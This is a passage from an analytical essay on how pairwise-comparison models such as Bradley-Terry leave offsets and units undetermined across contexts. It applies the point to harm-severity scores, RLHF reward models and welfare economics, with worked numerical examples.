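Many analysts discourage large scores by adding a *ridge penalty*, a term proportional to the sum of the squared scores. Fang and colleagues mention it as a way to guarantee a unique solution whatever the votes. The guarantee holds even for disconnected graphs, so software can return a full set of scores that look comparable across contexts when they aren't.

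Shifting all the medical scores by the same amount doesn't affect the fit to the votes, so the best offset is the one with the smallest penalty. The sum of squares is 35.0 for medical scores of 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4. It is 6.0 for scores of 0, 1.1 and 2.2, and 2.4 for scores of −1.1, 0 and 1.1. For any given gaps between scores, the sum of squares is smallest when the average is zero, so the penalty gives every context the same average severity. A separate sum constraint in each context makes the same assumption, but it is easier to miss in the penalty.

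Making the penalty very small doesn't remove the assumption, because the votes contain no information about the offset, so even a tiny penalty determines it. A weak penalty does stop mattering for the gaps within a context once there is enough data.

Bayesian analysis has the same problem, although it can show the uncertainty. Suppose an analyst's prior treats the six scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The difference between the average medical score and the average privacy score then has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.63, both before any votes and after a million votes within the contexts.

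The analysis would put P3 above M1 by 2.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.63, and so report a 91% probability that P3 is worse. That probability depends on the prior belief that the two lists have similar averages, because the votes show only that P3 is at the top of its list and M1 is at the bottom of its own. If the analyst publishes only the most probable scores, which is what a ridge penalty produces, readers won't see the standard deviation.

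An analyst who believes that medical harms are usually worse can give medicine a higher prior average. This is reasonable if the analyst discloses it, but the offset then comes from the analyst's judgement, not the panel's.

### What shared features assume

Another approach is to describe every harm by the same features, such as how long it lasts, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The analyst uses the votes to estimate how much each feature adds to severity. If the medical votes show that each extra month of suffering adds half a point, the analyst applies the same half point to privacy harms. The severity of a harm is then the weighted sum of its features, which produces a definite offset between medicine and privacy.

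It works by assuming that two harms with the same features are equally severe whatever context they belong to. To relax that assumption, the analyst could add a separate constant for each context:

u = α(context) + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the *x*'s are the features and the *w*'s are their weights. The constant α cancels whenever judges compare two harms from the same context, so within-context votes can't be used to tell whether α is the same for medicine and privacy. Judges might also think it wrong to expose someone's private information, apart from any suffering that follows. All three privacy harms have that feature and none of the medical harms do, so the feature cancels from every comparison the panel made and the votes don't constrain its weight.

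The analyst can test whether the features work the same way in both contexts. If the weight on a month of suffering comes out at 0.5 in medicine and 2 in privacy, they don't. But even if both weights are 0.5, the two contexts' constants can still differ.

Shared features settle the offset only if the analyst gives harms no scores of their own beyond those features, which assumes that the listed features account for everything that makes a harm severe. Fang and colleagues explain that when a feature of an item never changes from one comparison to the next, the feature's effect can be absorbed into the item's own score. If the analyst lets each harm have such a score in addition to its features, each context's offset is free again.

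### The same constant in reward models

Free offsets also occur in one of the main ways of training language models. A *reward model* is a network that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. The votes that train it usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so each prompt is a context, although a high score now means a good answer and not a severe harm. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard training loss for one vote:

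loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here *r* is the reward, *x* is the prompt and σ is the logistic curve. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, and the loss depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, *f*(*x*). Equivalent reward functions predict identical votes, so a reward model's "zero level is arbitrary for each prompt" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

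Developers have mostly been able to live with this, because *f*(*x*) doesn't affect the chatbot they are trying to train. Rafailov and colleagues show why. In the standard method, the ideal chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the probability that the chatbot gave the answer before this training, and β controls how far training may move it. Adding *f*(*x*) to the reward multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every answer to the prompt. The factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

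Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that even infinite data often leaves several reward functions that fit equally well. This ambiguity is harmless if they all give the same result in the intended use. Reward functions that differ only by an offset for each prompt agree on the best answer to each prompt, but they can disagree about whether a bad answer to one prompt is worse than a bad answer to another.

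This is consistent with one of their theorems, in which comparisons between complete sequences of behaviour leave a single constant shared by all starting points instead of one constant for each. The theorem assumes that judges also compare sequences with different starting points. If the starting points are prompts, those comparisons connect the graph, so *K* is 1.

#### A zero that depends on the original chatbot

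Rafailov and colleagues' own method, DPO, trains the chatbot directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. It still implies a reward for each answer, β ln(π/π_ref), where π is the answer's probability after training and π_ref is its probability before. This formula fixes the offset for every prompt, because an answer has a reward of zero if training leaves its probability unchanged.

An answer can have an implied reward of zero and still be dangerous. Suppose the original chatbot gives only equally dangerous answers to one prompt and only equally harmless answers to another. Judges comparing answers to the same prompt have no reason to prefer one over another, so ideal training leaves the chatbot's probabilities unchanged. The dangerous and harmless answers therefore all get an implied reward of zero.

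#### When several reward models disagree about zero

Free offsets cause trouble when developers combine reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) scored each answer with several reward models to stop chatbots from exploiting the errors of a single one. Such scores can be combined by taking the minimum, which is a cautious choice, or the median, but they point out that both are meaningless if each model has its own offset for the prompt.

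For example, suppose three reward models score answers A and B as follows.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |

A has the higher minimum score, although two of the three models score B higher. Adding 10 to both of model 1's scores wouldn't change which answer it scores higher, but the minimums would become 5 for A and 7 for B, so B would have the higher minimum. The rule therefore picks out the model with the lowest offset, rather than the most pessimistic judgement of each answer as intended.

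Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. All the models then use roughly the same zero for a given prompt, which is what the researchers needed. The penalty doesn't make different prompts comparable, because it pulls a pair of answers that both recommend an overdose towards the same average as a pair of excellent answers. Reward models trained on labels for individual answers, such as whether a text is toxic, don't have a free offset.

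### Where a trained network's offset comes from

A trained reward model still outputs a number for every answer, so it has a definite offset for every prompt. Since the votes don't determine these offsets, something else must.

Part of the explanation is where training starts. Developers usually take a language model already trained on a lot of text and add a final layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. Before this network is trained on any votes, it already gives some prompts higher scores than others.

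Training then moves the offsets as a side effect. Each vote pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down by equal amounts, so it doesn't directly push their average. If the final layer adds a constant to every score, the votes never push that constant either. But the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that separates two answers to one prompt also changes the scores of answers to other prompts.

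In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that a reward model had trained on and replaced the prompt with randomly chosen ones. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred around their original values, so the scores seem to depend heavily on the answer and much less on the question. If a network has learned to reward clear, detailed answers in general, a prompt that tends to get such answers will probably have a high offset. This is the shared-features approach, except that nobody chose the features, and they are hard to list.

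The resulting offsets carry some information about helpfulness. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested them on 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They used each of six open reward models to select the top 30% of answers from the whole pool, which required comparing answers to different prompts. The selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

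The researchers then removed most of each model's offsets by subtracting, for every prompt, the average score of a separate set of answers to that prompt. This changed no ranking within any prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their offsets therefore contained useful information about which prompts had better answers, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on offsets.

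This is the strongest argument for trusting a network to compare contexts, and it is also a reason against routinely centring scores by prompt when cleaning data. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier work normalised rewards to average zero for every prompt. Doing so is harmless for training a chatbot, but it discards any information the offsets had captured.

The offsets were still the weakest part of the scores. Choosing better how many answers to take from each prompt, while keeping each model's ranking within prompts, could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the rankings within prompts would have added only about another 0.05. These ratings measured helpfulness, and a network with good offsets for helpfulness could still have poor ones for severity. Detail and good organisation usually make an answer more helpful, but they may also make instructions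 for finding someone's home more harmful.

Offsets may also be unstable from one network to the next. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on the same votes, starting from language models that differed only in the random seed of their original training. The reward models were about equally accurate on new votes of the same kind. But when two of them with different starting models each chose the best of 16 answers to a prompt, they disagreed more than half the time. The training votes bear on these choices within a prompt but don't constrain the offsets, so it would be surprising if the offsets were more consistent across networks.

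Modrzejewski and Radzikowski improved the offsets by adding information that the votes lack. They trained small reward models on 5,239 prompts with four rated answers each. Some models learned the average of each prompt's four ratings as well as the differences between them, while others learned only the differences. At the larger of two sizes, the models that learned the averages were slightly worse at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% correct against 76.1%), but the answers they selected from the whole pool had ratings 0.12 points higher. This advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the averages among the prompts before training, so it came from the information about how good each prompt's answers were.

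## How noise and disagreement set the unit of the scale

Suppose someone settles the offset by establishing that needless worry (M1) and a leaked email address (P1) are equally severe. Both harms then score zero, and a delayed treatment (M2) and a leaked home address (P2) both score 1.1. But M2 and P2 are equally severe only if one point of score represents the same amount of severity in medicine as in privacy, which depends on how noisy the judgements were in each context.

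### Severity divided by noise

Let *s* be the severity that judges perceive and σ the noise in their judgements, meaning how widely their impressions scatter. With the noise written out, the Bradley-Terry formula is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sₐ − s_b)/σ))

The vote depends only on the gap in severity divided by the noise, σ. A gap of 1.1 with a noise of 1 gives a 75% vote, and so does a gap of 2.2 with a noise of 2. Software sets σ to 1, so the score it reports is *u* = *s*/σ, and one point of score represents σ units of severity.

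Suppose the panel took its time over the medical harms but rushed through the privacy harms at the end of a long session, making its privacy judgements twice as noisy. The medical severities are 0, 1.1 and 2.2, but the same votes for privacy now imply severities of 0, 2.2 and 4.4. A leaked home address (P2) is then as severe as an overdose (M3), although neither the votes nor the offset has changed. Even careful judges could be noisier about privacy if the consequences of a leaked address are harder to picture than those of an overdose.

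*Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides on choice models from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, shows that people choose every option equally often as the noise grows without limit, and always choose the best one as it shrinks to zero. The same gap in severity can therefore produce a tiny or an enormous gap in scores, depending on the noise. The slides set the scale to 1 because it can't be identified, although they note that a quantity can exist without being identifiable.

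### The same problem in marketing and sociology

Researchers who study consumer choice often fit a logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to several options, and compare the coefficients from two groups of customers. Swait and Louviere pointed out in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993) that each group's coefficients depend partly on how noisy its choices are. If one group's coefficients are all half the size of the other's, the two groups may have the same tastes and differ only in how consistently they choose. Swait and Louviere recommended testing for this before concluding that tastes differ.

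*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) shows how easily the problem can produce a false finding. Allison used data on 301 male and 177 female biochemists to predict promotion to associate professor. Each additional published article appeared to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a statistically significant difference that suggested universities rewarded men twice as much for the same work.

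But the women's coefficients were smaller for every predictor, which is what greater noise would produce. Women's careers at the time varied more, so factors missing from the data may have mattered more for their promotions. Allison fitted a model in which every predictor had the same true effect for both sexes and only the noise differed. It estimated that the noise was 26% lower for men, and a test did not reject the model (p = 0.13). The example doesn't show that universities treated men and women equally, and Allison warned against drawing any substantive conclusion from it.

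He couldn't estimate both differences at once, because a model that lets all the effects and the noise differ between groups isn't identified. An analyst must assume that at least one effect is the same in both groups. For harms, this would mean assuming that the difference in severity between some pair of medical harms equals the difference between some pair of privacy harms, unless extra judgements supply the ratio of the units. Noise can stretch or shrink an effect but can't change its sign, so it can't explain why two groups disagree about which of two harms is worse.

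### Wavering judges and divided panels

So far, noise has meant that each judge wavers. A 75% vote for M2 over M1 could also come from a panel in which nobody wavers, with three-quarters of the judges convinced that M2 is worse and the rest convinced that M1 is. If each judge answers only once, this panel looks the same as one whose judges waver, but asking every judge the same question again would tell them apart.

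| Answers to the same question asked twice | Every judge wavers | Three in four firmly pick M2 |
|---|---|---|
| M2 both times | 56% | 75% |
| M1 both times | 6% | 25% |
| One of each | 38% | 0% |

In the firm panel, the 75% is only the share of judges who pick M2. If those judges came to see M2 as ten times further above M1, the share would still be 75% and the score gap would still be 1.1. In the wavering panel, each judge would pick M2 more often if they saw a larger gap between the harms, so only that panel's score gap reflects how far apart judges think the harms are.

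Repeating a question helps only if the judge considers it afresh the second time. A judge who remembers saying M2 may say it again to be consistent, and the panel would then seem more certain than it is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how well training on comparisons serves users who disagree. Its model allows a user's two answers about the same pair to be perfectly correlated, in which case the second answer adds no information.

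### What pooling does to a gap

In most panels, judges waver in their own answers and disagree with each other. Suppose 80% of judges rate an overdose (M3) three points more severe than a delayed treatment (M2). The other 20% rate the delay three points more severe, because they think hospitals can usually treat an overdose while an untreated disease keeps progressing. If every judge has a noise of 1, each picks the harm they consider worse 95% of the time.

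Together, the judges pick M3 in 77% of votes, which gives a score gap of 1.22. Their individual gaps average 1.8 (80% of 3, minus 20% of 3). If every judge had seen a gap of 1.8, M3 would have won 86% of votes. Pooling the opposed views makes the gap about a third smaller than the average, much as extra noise would.

If judges' individual gaps follow a bell curve, the score gap in Thurstone's model is the average gap divided by √(1 + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the individual gaps, measured in units of the noise in one judge's comparison. Allison gives the same formula for unmeasured factors in a regression. If τ is 1.73, the score gap is half the average gap. The unit of the scale is therefore larger in a context where judges disagree than in one where they agree, even if every judge is equally careful in both.

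Disagreement can also distort the scores within one context, because some pairs are more controversial than others. Suppose all the judges above agree that M2 is 1.8 points worse than M1. The average gaps from M1 to M2 and from M2 to M3 are then equal, but 86% of votes rate M2 worse than M1 and 77% rate M3 worse than M2, so the first gap looks about 50% larger. The share that rates M3 worse than M1 is 84%, which is below 86% and so violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though every judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies when a Bradley-Terry model can represent pooled votes.

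Pooling judgements can even reverse the order of two harms, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator*. In a version of their example adapted to harms, 70% of judges think harm A is one point more severe than harm B, and 30% think it is ten points less severe. A gets 51% of the votes and so scores higher, although judges on average place it 2.3 points below B. A would still score higher if the minority thought it was a hundred points less severe.

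Aouad and colleagues find that when the differences between items follow a bell curve, the standard fit is proportional to a weighted average of the judges' views. Each judge's weight is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the pairs, where *p* is the probability of choosing the first item. For a single pair, this is 0.25 for someone who picks at random and only 0.01 for someone who picks the same harm 99% of the time. Their conclusion that the fit ignores the people who care most goes slightly too far. Each vote counts once however strongly the judge feels, and as a judge's views become stronger, the weight falls but the gaps it multiplies grow. Under their assumptions, the judge's influence therefore levels off instead of vanishing.

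Their remedy uses only which harm the majority judged worse in each comparison, not the size of the majority. It recovers the order of the average severities, but not the unit of the scale, if disagreement is symmetric. This means that for every judge who places a harm above its average severity, another places it equally far below. In a test that didn't assume symmetry, with simulated people modelled on real ones, the remedy reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But symmetry seems doubtful for some harms. People who have been stalked may think a leaked address is far worse than the average judge does, with no matching group who think it far milder.

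### Scores as shares of victories

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry fit measures when judges disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but is missing from the model, such as who the judge is or which criterion they have in mind. "Context" here does not mean a set of harms. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the items by Borda count, which is their average share of the vote.

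The best-fitting scores make each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An item with a higher score is predicted to win a larger share of votes against any opponent, so the item that wins more votes overall must have the higher score.

Suppose judges compare leaks of a medical diagnosis, a home address and an email address. Sixty percent firmly rank the diagnosis worst, then the home address, then the email address. The other 40% don't mind who knows about their health, and firmly rank the home address worst, then the email address, then the diagnosis.

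| Leak | Against diagnosis | Against home address | Against email address | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Home address | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Email address | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The Bradley-Terry fit puts the home address 0.3 points above the diagnosis and predicts that 57% of judges will call the address worse, but 60% call the diagnosis worse. The diagnosis would have had the higher score if the email address had not been on the list. The effect of other items on the list may also explain the mismatch between homicide and rape in Thurstone's data.

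Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count uses only where each judge ranks a harm among those listed, not how severe the judge thinks it is. If a judge already ranks a harm as the worst, thinking it even worse doesn't raise its score. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not see information about grants for low-income students, so training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This helps the majority a little but hurts the students who need the money much more.

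The fit recovers the order of the average severities if each harm's deviations from its average are independent and follow the same distribution for every harm, and that distribution isn't too unusual. But in general, no method can always recover this order from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The researchers note that giving extreme views their full weight could be dangerous in some settings, so a low weight on intensity isn't always a defect. Still, an evaluator who wants average severity should not assume that the scores measure it.

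Their own method estimates a mean and a scatter for each item, much like Thurstone's general law without the correlations. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. The answers themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in estimated utility when they trained the model on one half at a time, but only 53% when they trained it on both together. The method can therefore detect that people are judging by different standards, even if nobody recorded the standards. It doesn't fix the unit, because doubling every mean and scatter leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

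### How many times to ask the same judge

If each person answers only once, their answers can't determine the average severity when people disagree, as Gölz and colleagues prove for average utility. Suppose every judge in one panel picks M2 over M1 75% of the time, so the average severity gap is 1.1. In a second panel, half the judges pick M2 99% of the time and half pick it 51% of the time, so the average gap is 2.3. M2 gets 75% of single votes in both panels. But if each judge answers twice, 56% of the first panel pick M2 both times, compared with 62% of the second.

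Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many repeats are enough to rank language models by their average utility. In their setup, researchers draw a user and a task at random, choose two models and have the user compare them on that task *d* times. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

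They prove that *d* must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that this rate of growth is enough. Halving Δ therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. With *d* answers per user, researchers can learn the population averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*^d, where *p* is a user's probability of picking the first model. Two populations can match on all of these averages and still have opposite rankings by average utility, but the largest Δ for which this can happen shrinks exponentially as *d* grows.

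The obvious method performs much worse. It estimates each user's gap, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results. The cap lowers estimates that are too high but leaves low ones alone, so averages can be biased, and removing the bias takes a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ². Their best alternative exploits the fact that the log odds equal an infinite sum:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = Σ ( p^k − (1 − p)^k ) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

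Here *p*^k is the probability that the first model wins *k* comparisons in a row, so researchers can estimate each term from runs of identical answers. Each user answers a random number of questions, usually very few, and the method gives longer runs extra weight to make up for their rarity. In simulations with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, the method needed an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per user and task.

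Aiyer and Shao also built populations from real votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups and used the models' scores in each group as utilities. When they shifted the prompts towards a deliberately difficult mix, the obvious method needed many more repeats, while the others were hardly affected. These repeats were simulated, so the experiment couldn't test whether real people give independent answers when they see the same pair again. Real repeats are scarce. A January 2024 Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

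The more important assumption for severity scores is that every judge has the same known noise on every task. This lets us convert a judge's log odds into a gap in utility. Without it, a judge who picks M2 99% of the time might see an enormous gap, or might see a modest one and judge very carefully. Asking each judge the same question several times can show whether split answers come from individual judges wavering or from judges disagreeing with each other, but not whether a judge's consistency comes from a large gap in severity or from low noise.

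Choice modellers have argued about whether a more flexible model could separate noise from differences in taste. Davis, Burton and Kragt explain that an analyst can estimate how much two groups differ in noise by assuming that they have the same preferences. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, accept that people differ in noise but call attempts to separate this from differences in taste misguided. Their objection applies to a panel of judges, since a judge with twice the noise gives the same answers as a judge who sees half the gap between two harms.

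### Groups that use a severity scale differently

Using ratings instead of comparisons doesn't guarantee a common unit either. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied how demographic groups use a severity scale from 0 to 4. In its first dataset, people of different ethnicities, ages and genders rated how harmful AI-generated images were, and trained raters labelled the same images safe or unsafe according to guidelines.

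The researchers measured whether each step up the scale came with a higher chance that trained raters had labelled an image unsafe, and whether each group scored unsafe images higher than safe ones. Latinx and East Asian groups made this distinction about as well as other groups did, but their individual steps tracked the trained raters' labels least well. Among East Asian raters, images scored 3 were not consistently more likely to be labelled unsafe than images scored 1. A two-point difference in this group's scores therefore indicated less about safety as the guidelines define it.

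Black groups had the lowest results on both measures when the researchers used the other crowd raters as the reference, but not when they used the trained raters' labels. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgement does. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, scale steps tracked the crowd's judgement less well among raters who considered religion important, and raters aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results.

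A low result means that a group departs from the chosen reference, which could be because the group is noisier or because it sees something the reference doesn't capture. The researchers say their measures can't explain the differences and shouldn't be a reason to exclude anyone. The study concerns ratings, so it doesn't measure the noise in pairwise comparisons, but it gives an evaluator good reason to doubt that two panels share a unit.

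### When each context has its own experts

If doctors compare the medical harms and lawyers compare the privacy harms, their votes alone can't show whether the severity gaps are the same size in both contexts. Suppose each panel votes 75%, 75% and 90%, as in the original example. Three explanations predict these votes. The severity gaps may be equal in the two contexts. The privacy gaps may be twice as large, but lawyers may judge twice as noisily as doctors. Or the privacy gaps may be twice as large and the panels equally careful, but privacy harms may be harder for anyone to judge.

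The panels may also mean different things by severity. Doctors might think mainly about lasting injury and lawyers about violated rights. If lawyers disagree more among themselves about how much a right matters, pooling their judgements further shrinks the score gaps between the harms they compared. Nobody could then tell whether the gaps were small because the lawyers disagreed or because privacy harms are close together in severity.

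Researchers who analyse examination marks know the problem well. In Winsteps' *Subsets.txt*, an example file for a program that adjusts ratings for lenient and harsh judges, a different pair of judges rates each group of scientists. Betty gets the highest score, but nobody can tell from the ratings whether she was the most able or had the most lenient judges. Groups of judges can also become separated by accident. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes judges who are supposed to change partners at every session but don't, which splits the data into groups that can't be compared.

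Leniency causes less trouble in pairwise comparisons, because a doctor who finds every harm mild finds both harms in a pair mild. Noise doesn't cancel like this, so separate panels leave both the unit and the offset uncertain. If the same people judge both contexts, the result can't be due to differences between doctors and lawyers. But they may find one context harder to judge than the other, so medicine and privacy may still have different units.

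## Which conclusions need comparable offsets and which need comparable units

An evaluator can't learn the offset between medicine and privacy from within-context votes, and those votes may not supply a common unit either. If two chatbots answer the same prompts and every answer has a score, the evaluator can often work out which does less harm across both contexts without knowing the offset, but doing so without a common unit is harder.

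### Why the offset cancels

Suppose systems A and B each answer 100 medical prompts and 100 privacy prompts, with these results:

| | M1 (worry) | M3 (overdose) | P1 (email address) | P3 (ex-partner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| System B | 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 |

B causes ten more overdoses than A, and A gives twenty more addresses to violent ex-partners.

If the evaluator uses the scores as weights, M1 and P1 each count as 0, and M3 and P3 each count as 2.2. A's total is 22 for medicine plus 66 for privacy, or 88. B's total is 44 for medicine plus 22 for privacy, or 66, so B does less harm.

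Adding a constant *b* to every medical score changes both totals by 100*b*, because each system gave 100 medical answers, so A is still 22 points worse. If *b* is −1, the totals are −12 for A and −34 for B. Neither system is doing any good, but the negative totals don't matter as long as the evaluator looks only at the difference between them.

The same argument works for any number of contexts. Let *N* be the number of prompts in a context, *T* the sum of a system's scores there, *k* the context's unit and *b* its offset. A system's total harm is then

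H = Σ (kT + Nb)

where the sum runs over contexts. Both systems answered the same *N* prompts, so *Nb* is the same for both, and

H(A) − H(B) = Σ k (T_A − T_B)

If each of 1,000 prompts is its own context, all 1,000 offsets disappear in this way.

The derivation requires every answer, including harmless ones, to have a score on its context's scale. The judges would therefore have to compare a "no harm" item with the medical harms, and another with the privacy harms. The evaluator doesn't have to assume that the two "no harm" items have the same score.

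### The unit stays in the sum

If one point represents *k* times as much severity in medicine as in privacy, A's total is 22*k* + 66 privacy points and B's is 44*k* + 22.

| Medicine's unit, relative to privacy's | A | B | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77 | 44 | B |
| 1 | 88 | 66 | B |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | tie |
| 3 | 132 | 154 | A |

The ranking reverses if medicine's unit is more than twice privacy's (*k* > 2). If the panel rushed the privacy harms and judged them twice as noisily as the medical harms, *k* is 0.5 and B's lead grows. If it rushed the medical harms instead and judged them twice as noisily, *k* is 2 and the systems tie.

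Units matter here only because each system does better in a different context. A system with 5 overdoses and 10 ex-partner leaks would do better than A in both contexts, so its total would be lower whatever the units.

### Using strengths as weights

An evaluator who dislikes negative weights might use the Bradley-Terry strengths, which are always positive. M1 and P1 have strength 1, and M3 and P3 have strength 9. A's total is 180 for medicine plus 340 for privacy, or 520. B's is 260 plus 180, or 440, so B still does less harm.

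But the offset no longer cancels. Adding *b* to the medical scores multiplies their strengths by *m* = e^b, so the totals become 180*m* + 340 for A and 260*m* + 180 for B. A does less harm when *m* is above 2, which corresponds to an offset of only 0.69. At that offset, two-thirds of judges would call needless worry worse than a leaked email address, but the panel never voted on that pair.

Strengths are also more sensitive than scores to the unit, because multiplying a score by *k* raises the strength to the power *k*. If M1 and P1 both keep a strength of 1, the ranking reverses once medicine's unit is 1.29 times privacy's when the weights are strengths, compared with 2 times when they are scores.

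### Conclusions that need more than a common unit

Many ordinary statements about harm depend on the offset, even when the scores are used as weights. Some also need a zero that means "no harm". This is a stronger requirement than comparable offsets, because adding 1 to every score in both contexts keeps the scores comparable across contexts but moves the zero.

| Conclusion | Common unit | Comparable offsets | Zero means "no harm" |
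|---|---|---|---|
| M3 is worse than M1 | no | no | no |
| B does less harm than A (same prompts, all answers scored) | yes | no | no |
| An answer is above one severity threshold for all contexts | yes | yes | no |
| B does less harm than A (unequal numbers of scored answers) | yes | yes | yes |
| A does twice as much harm as B | yes | yes | yes |
| One risk is worse than another (severity times probability) | yes | yes | yes |

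**Thresholds.** Suppose the evaluator counts every answer with a score of at least 2. A has 40 and B has 30, so B looks safer. If the privacy scores were all one point lower, P3 would score 1.2 and drop out of the count. Only overdoses would remain, 10 for A and 20 for B, so A would look safer. Shifting every score in both contexts by the same amount isn't a problem, because the evaluator can shift the threshold by that amount too.

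When two systems have unequal numbers of scored answers, two common conventions for setting the zero point can lead to different conclusions about which system is better. Suppose the software fails to score 20 of B's M1 answers, so that the medical offset enters A's total 100 times and B's only 80 times. If the evaluator sets M1 and P1 to zero, B still leads by 66 to 88. If the evaluator instead centres each context's scores on zero (−1.1, 0 and 1.1), both systems total −132.

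Averaging the scores within each context before adding them up removes the offset again, since each average contains it once. But the average is fair only if the missing answers resemble the scored ones. Here the missing answers were all mild, so B's medical average is 0.55 instead of 0.44. A single average over all of a system's answers doesn't remove the offset, because medical answers make up half of A's scored answers but only 44% of B's.

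Suppose the 330 mild answers in the example had caused no harm, and the evaluator counted each as zero without putting "no harm" on either scale. The totals would then be 88 + 10*b* for A and 66 + 20*b* for B, because only the overdoses would include the medical offset. The ranking would reverse when *b* is above 2.2. The two chatbot versions with 13 and 9 incidents had the same problem.

Asking judges to compare each harm with "no harm" does little to solve this problem, because almost everyone will call a real harm worse, and near-unanimous votes give little information about the size of a gap.

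Ratios of total harm depend on where zero is set. System A's total of 88 is a third more than system B's 66, but if every score goes up by 1, the totals become 288 and 266, and A's is only 8% more. The evaluator can still compare differences. If system C totals 77 on the same prompts, replacing A with B removes twice as much harm as replacing A with C, whatever the offsets, provided the units are right.

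**Multiplying severity by probability** requires a scale where zero means "no harm", because the formula counts cases where the harm doesn't happen as zero. A 10% chance of an overdose (M3) gives 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22, and a 15% chance of a leaked home address (P2) gives 0.15 × 1.1 = 0.165, so the medical risk looks larger. Adding 2 to every severity score changes the products to 0.42 and 0.465, so the privacy risk looks larger.

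### The same problem in welfare economics

Economists have long studied how a planner could rank policies using numbers for each person's welfare, when different people's numbers may have different offsets and units. Ranking AI systems by their harm across contexts is the same problem, with contexts in place of people, systems in place of policies, and harm as negative welfare. This substitution has some precedent in Hedden and Nebel (2024), which uses social choice theory to study how the dimensions of a concept combine into an overall judgement.

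D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, classify what the planner knows by which changes to the welfare numbers must leave the ranking of policies alone. They also impose some conditions on the ranking. Two of these are that the order of two policies depends only on people's welfare under those two, and that a policy that helps someone and hurts nobody is better. Their results for four kinds of information, with a few further conditions in the last case, look like this when translated to contexts:

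| Offsets | Units | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| free | free | one context decides |
| free | common | the sum, if all contexts count alike |
| common but arbitrary | free | one context decides |
| only the order of levels is known, across all contexts | | the worst-off context decides, with the next-worst breaking ties |

The second row is a stronger result than the cancellation shown above. If offsets are free and the ranking must treat all contexts alike, adding up is the *only* rule that meets the conditions. An evaluator couldn't, for example, judge each system by its worst context. That rule favours B in the example, where A's worst total is 66 for privacy and B's is 44 for medicine. But raising the medical scores by 0.3, which free offsets allow, takes B's worst total to 74 and leaves A's at 66, so A wins.

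A simple sum ignores how welfare is distributed, as d'Aspremont and Gevers note, and critics of utilitarianism object to it for that reason. Someone who thinks it especially bad for a chatbot's harms to be concentrated in one context needs to know the offsets to act on that view.

#### When both are free

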